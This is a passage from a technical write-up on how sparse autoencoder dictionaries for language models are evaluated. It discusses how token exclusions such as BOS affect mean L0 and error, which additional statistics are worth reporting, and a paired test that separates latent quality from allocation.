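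## What should be reported beside mean L0?

Many published gaps between fixed-k and variable-count dictionaries are a few per cent of the error. Changing which tokens are averaged can shift results by more than that, so mean L0 values can be compared only if each is reported with a description of its token set.

### Which tokens published work counts

Some researchers leave special tokens, such as BOS and the end-of-sequence marker, out of their evaluations, and others keep them:

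| Source | Dictionaries | Tokens in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma Scope | All except start, end and padding tokens |
| Karvonen and colleagues | SAEBench | All except start, end and padding tokens |
| He and colleagues | Llama Scope | 50 million held-out tokens; the description of the metrics gives no rule for special tokens |
| Bussmann and colleagues | BatchTopK | No exclusion stated; BOS appears in the histogram of counts |
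| Delisle and Tan | TopK dictionaries for ten models | All except padding |

Papers also differ on whether to train on start and end tokens. Lieberum et al. and He et al. leave them out, while Delisle and Tan keep them. He et al. put a start token in front of every document, so the language model still processes it, and then discard its activation.

Many researchers train with a shared library, such as SAELens or dictionary_learning, whose settings then determine the token set. The example in SAELens' *Training SAEs* uses contexts of 256 tokens, so one token in 256 is at position 0. Authors who use these libraries should state whether their run kept the special tokens. Reporting "default settings" isn't enough, because defaults can change between versions.

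Exclusion rules that sound alike can remove different tokens. Delisle and Tan found that PC1, the direction that high-norm tokens dominate, accounted for 76.5% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations across all tokens. Dropping position 0 lowered this only to 66.7%, but dropping every special token lowered it to 14.9%. This would happen if some sequences had padding before the text, because BOS would then come after position 0.

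Leaving BOS out of the averages is also different from leaving it out of the model's input. When Delisle and Tan ran Gemma 2 2B without adding a BOS token, PC1's share fell to 8.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from 96.6% to 98.2%, probably because the first word had a high norm instead.

For chat models, filtering out special tokens may not be enough, because the prefix that introduces the user's message can also contain ordinary words. When Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they left out the whole prefix because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

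### Why the averages don't compare

Which of two dictionaries has the lower mean L0 can depend on which tokens are included in the average. Suppose that, in texts of 128 tokens including BOS, dictionary A averages 33 active latents on ordinary tokens and has 5 on BOS, while dictionary B averages 32 and has 400. B has the lower mean L0 if BOS is excluded (32 against 33), but A does if BOS is included (32.8 against 34.9).

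The error also depends on the chunk length and on whether the first position is counted, even for a fixed-k dictionary, whose L0 can't change. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the normalised error of the released Pythia-160M dictionary rose from 2.4% to 4.0% on chunks of 128 tokens and from 6.3% to 8.6% on chunks of 512. A frontier plot could therefore show the same dictionary with any of four errors.

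Papers also divide the error by different quantities. He et al. divide by the squared length of the activation instead of its squared distance from the mean activation. Over a whole evaluation set, the squared lengths add up to at least as much as the squared distances, so dividing by them gives an equal or higher explained variance.

Two measurements of a dictionary's mean L0 can differ even when they exclude the same tokens. Delisle and Tan ran released dictionaries on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in contexts of 128 tokens, and excluded start, end and padding tokens as the releases had. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, labelled with L0s of 42 and 75, averaged 49.4 and 88.8. One for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, labelled 41, averaged 42.0. The six Llama Scope dictionaries, which He and colleagues had set to average 50, averaged between 29 and 35. OpenAI's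 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 stayed at 32.0. Because L0 rose for some dictionaries and fell for others, no single correction would convert an L0 from one corpus and text length to another.

### Two dictionaries that tie

An invented example shows what measures beyond mean L0 would add. Every text consists of a BOS token followed by three stretches of 33 ordinary tokens each, for 100 tokens in total. The squared distance from the mean activation is 100 for each ordinary token's activation and 10,100 for the BOS activation, so the BOS activation is about ten times as far from the mean.

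Dictionary A has 331 active latents on BOS and 21, 31 or 41 on ordinary tokens, with each count equally common in every stretch. Dictionary B has one active latent on BOS. It has 22 on every ordinary token in the first stretch, 35 in the second and 46 in the third.

| Measure | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0, all tokens | 34 | 34 |
| Normalised error, all tokens | 10% | 10% |
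| Mean L0 without BOS | 31 | 34.3 |
| Normalised error without BOS | 13.3% | 20% |
| Median count | 31 | 35 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles of the count | 21 and 41 | 22 and 46 |
| Largest count | 331 | 46 |
| Average count in each stretch | 31, 31, 31 | 22, 35, 46 |
| Average squared error in each stretch | 8, 14, 18 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Average squared error at low, middle and high counts | 12, 13, 15 | 20, 20, 20 |
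| Squared error on BOS | 680 | 20 |

A frontier plot over all tokens would put both dictionaries at the same point. On ordinary tokens, A uses fewer latents and has a third less error. A single token per text cancels that advantage in the averages, which could happen if A's training data had no BOS tokens.

**The mean with and without special tokens.** Delisle and Tan already report error both ways for several dictionaries. With both means and the share q of special tokens, a reader can recover the count on those tokens:

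special-token count = mean without them + (mean with them − mean without them) / q

For A, this gives 31 + 3/0.01 = 331. When special tokens are rare, small rounding errors in the means cause large errors in the result. If a paper rounds both means to one decimal place, their difference can be off by 0.1, which makes the recovered count uncertain by about 100 latents in texts of 1,024 tokens. It's safer to report the number of active latents on special tokens directly.

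Papers should report the **median and percentiles** as numbers, because readers can't take exact values off histograms like those from Bussmann and colleagues and from Ayonrinde. Percentiles are also less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation, which is 31 for A and 10 for B even though A's counts on ordinary tokens vary less than B's. But percentiles can miss rare values. The 5th and 95th percentiles of A and B are similar and don't reveal the count of 331 on BOS.

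The largest count shows extremes that the percentiles miss, but it tends to grow with the size of the evaluation set, so it should be reported with the number of tokens and, ideally, the token on which it occurred. The share of inputs with no active latent, which *Beyond Token Scale* tracks, would also be worth reporting.

The largest count can also expose mistakes, because the mean cannot exceed it. Delisle and Tan found that their original code had counted active latents over 106,496 activations but divided by 100,000, and they corrected the affected L0 values. For a TopK dictionary with k = 64, the uncorrected mean could reach 68.2, even though no token has more than 64 active latents. In a variable-count dictionary, a mean 6.5% too high would look normal.

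Reporting only L0 or only error by position can mislead. In the example, a plot of error alone would make B seem to handle all parts of a text equally well, although it uses more than twice as many latents at the end as at the start. A plot of L0 alone would make A look steady, although its error more than doubles. Lieberum and colleagues plotted error by position. He and colleagues reported both L0 and error on documents of 8,192 tokens, and found that the decline in performance levels off towards the end.

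Results should also be reported separately for each kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues tested their dictionaries on separate parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection, and found that the language model's loss rose least on mathematics problems and most on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. They suspect that the cause is the mostly English training data. A dictionary with fixed thresholds can also have a different L0 on each part, so both L0 and the rise in loss are needed for every part to interpret such results fairly.

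**Error grouped by count.** If error rises steeply with the number of active latents, the tokens with the most latents may still need more. But error may also rise because hard tokens get more latents and remain hard, so the slope alone doesn't prove that the allocation is poor. A more direct check would remove the weakest active latent from every token and record how much the error rises. By the allocation argument in the previous section, this rise should be about the same at every count if the dictionary distributes its latents well.

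Ordinary and high-norm tokens would each have their own plot of error against the mean number of active latents in that group. Delisle and Tan come close to this by splitting the error outside PC1 by norm, though only at one value of k. Their split shows that their bypass method, which removes PC1 before training, helps much more on high-norm tokens. In GPT-2, it reduces the error outside PC1 by 57% on high-norm tokens but by only 1.9% on ordinary ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reductions are 88% and 15%.

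A paper that leaves high-norm tokens out of such plots has to state its cut-off. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen3-8B, the choice of cut-off mattered at layer 30, though not at layers 7 and 18. At layer 30, cut-offs of 5 and 10 times the median norm each removed 0.82% of tokens, but a cut-off of 20 times removed none. With k = 50, the dictionary's normalised error at that layer was 28% with either lower cut-off and 7% with the highest.

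**How much of the mean comes from dense latents.** He and colleagues aimed to keep latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the dictionary. At a mean L0 of 50, all their dictionaries meet this target, because the latent densities add up to 50 and so at most 500 latents can be that dense. That is 1.5% of their smaller dictionaries and a smaller share of the larger ones. Reporting how many of the 50 active latents on an average token are dense would be more informative.

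The case for reporting percentiles, largest counts, error by count and separate frontiers rests on arithmetic like this, not on recommendations in these papers. Every measure here except the dense latents and the removal check needs only four numbers per token: the count, the squared error, the position and the squared distance from the mean. For an evaluation set like Gemma Scope's, with 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, these would take only about 34 megabytes at four bytes per number. Authors could release the whole file and let readers choose their own exclusions.

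### Giving two dictionaries the same counts

None of these measures separates better latents from a better allocation of them. A paired test could do so by giving a fixed-k and a variable-count dictionary the same number of active latents on every token:

1. Run the variable-count dictionary on the evaluation set and record its count n_t on each token.
2. Run the fixed-k dictionary on the same tokens, but keep its n_t largest pre-activations on token t instead of k.
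3. Subtract one dictionary's squared error from the other's on each token, and average the differences.

The counts now match everywhere, so a remaining gap can't come from how the dictionaries distribute latents between tokens. It must come from the latents themselves or from how well each encoder selects and scales them. The reverse test is also useful: run the variable-count dictionary with its k largest pre-activations on every token. Together, the two dictionaries and the two sets of counts give four errors, with invented values here:

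| | k latents on every token | The variable dictionary's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-k dictionary | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Variable-count dictionary | 13.9% | 13.6% |

The usual comparison is between 14.3% and 13.6%, a gap of 0.7 points. By the paired test, which compares the two errors on the right, 0.5 points come from the latents and 0.2 from allocation. If we compare the two errors on the left instead, 0.4 points come from the latents and 0.3 from allocation. The splits differ because the variable dictionary benefits more from its own counts than the fixed-k dictionary benefits from those same counts, so a paper should report all four errors.

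Two published experiments come close to running this test. The fixed-count and threshold runs in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* cover three of the four cells, but the TopK dictionary got its uneven counts from its own threshold rather than from the BatchTopK dictionary. Delisle and Tan gave their ordinary and bypass dictionaries the same total budget but did not require the same number of active latents on each token.

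The test may be unfair to a fixed-k dictionary in two ways. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries overfit to k, so one trained at a single k would be at a disadvantage on tokens where n_t is far above it. The recorded counts also suit the dictionary that produced them. A fixed-k dictionary with different directions might need its extra latents on other tokens, and the test would then understate how much it could gain from allocating latents freely across tokens.

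With JumpReLU, the active latents aren't always the n_t largest pre-activations, because each latent has its own threshold. In the paired test, the variable-count dictionary should therefore keep the latents that its own thresholds select. For the reverse test, researchers would have to choose how to rank latents, for example by how far each pre-activation exceeds its threshold.

Tokens in the same text resemble one another, so treating a million tokens as a million independent observations would make a small difference look more certain than it is. Delisle and Tan handle a similar problem by resampling whole articles from their 75 ranking articles 1,000 times to get confidence intervals for how often important latents reappear. The same procedure would work for the paired errors.

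Matching the counts after training also leaves out any effect that a variable count has during training. If BatchTopK learns better directions because it can use more latents on complicated tokens, the improvement will appear in the paired test as a difference in the latents, although the variable count caused it. To measure that effect, researchers could train one new dictionary with the per-token counts of a finished BatchTopK dictionary and another with the same counts shuffled between tokens. Both would have the same mean and spread of counts, but only the first would use more latents on the tokens where the BatchTopK dictionary did.
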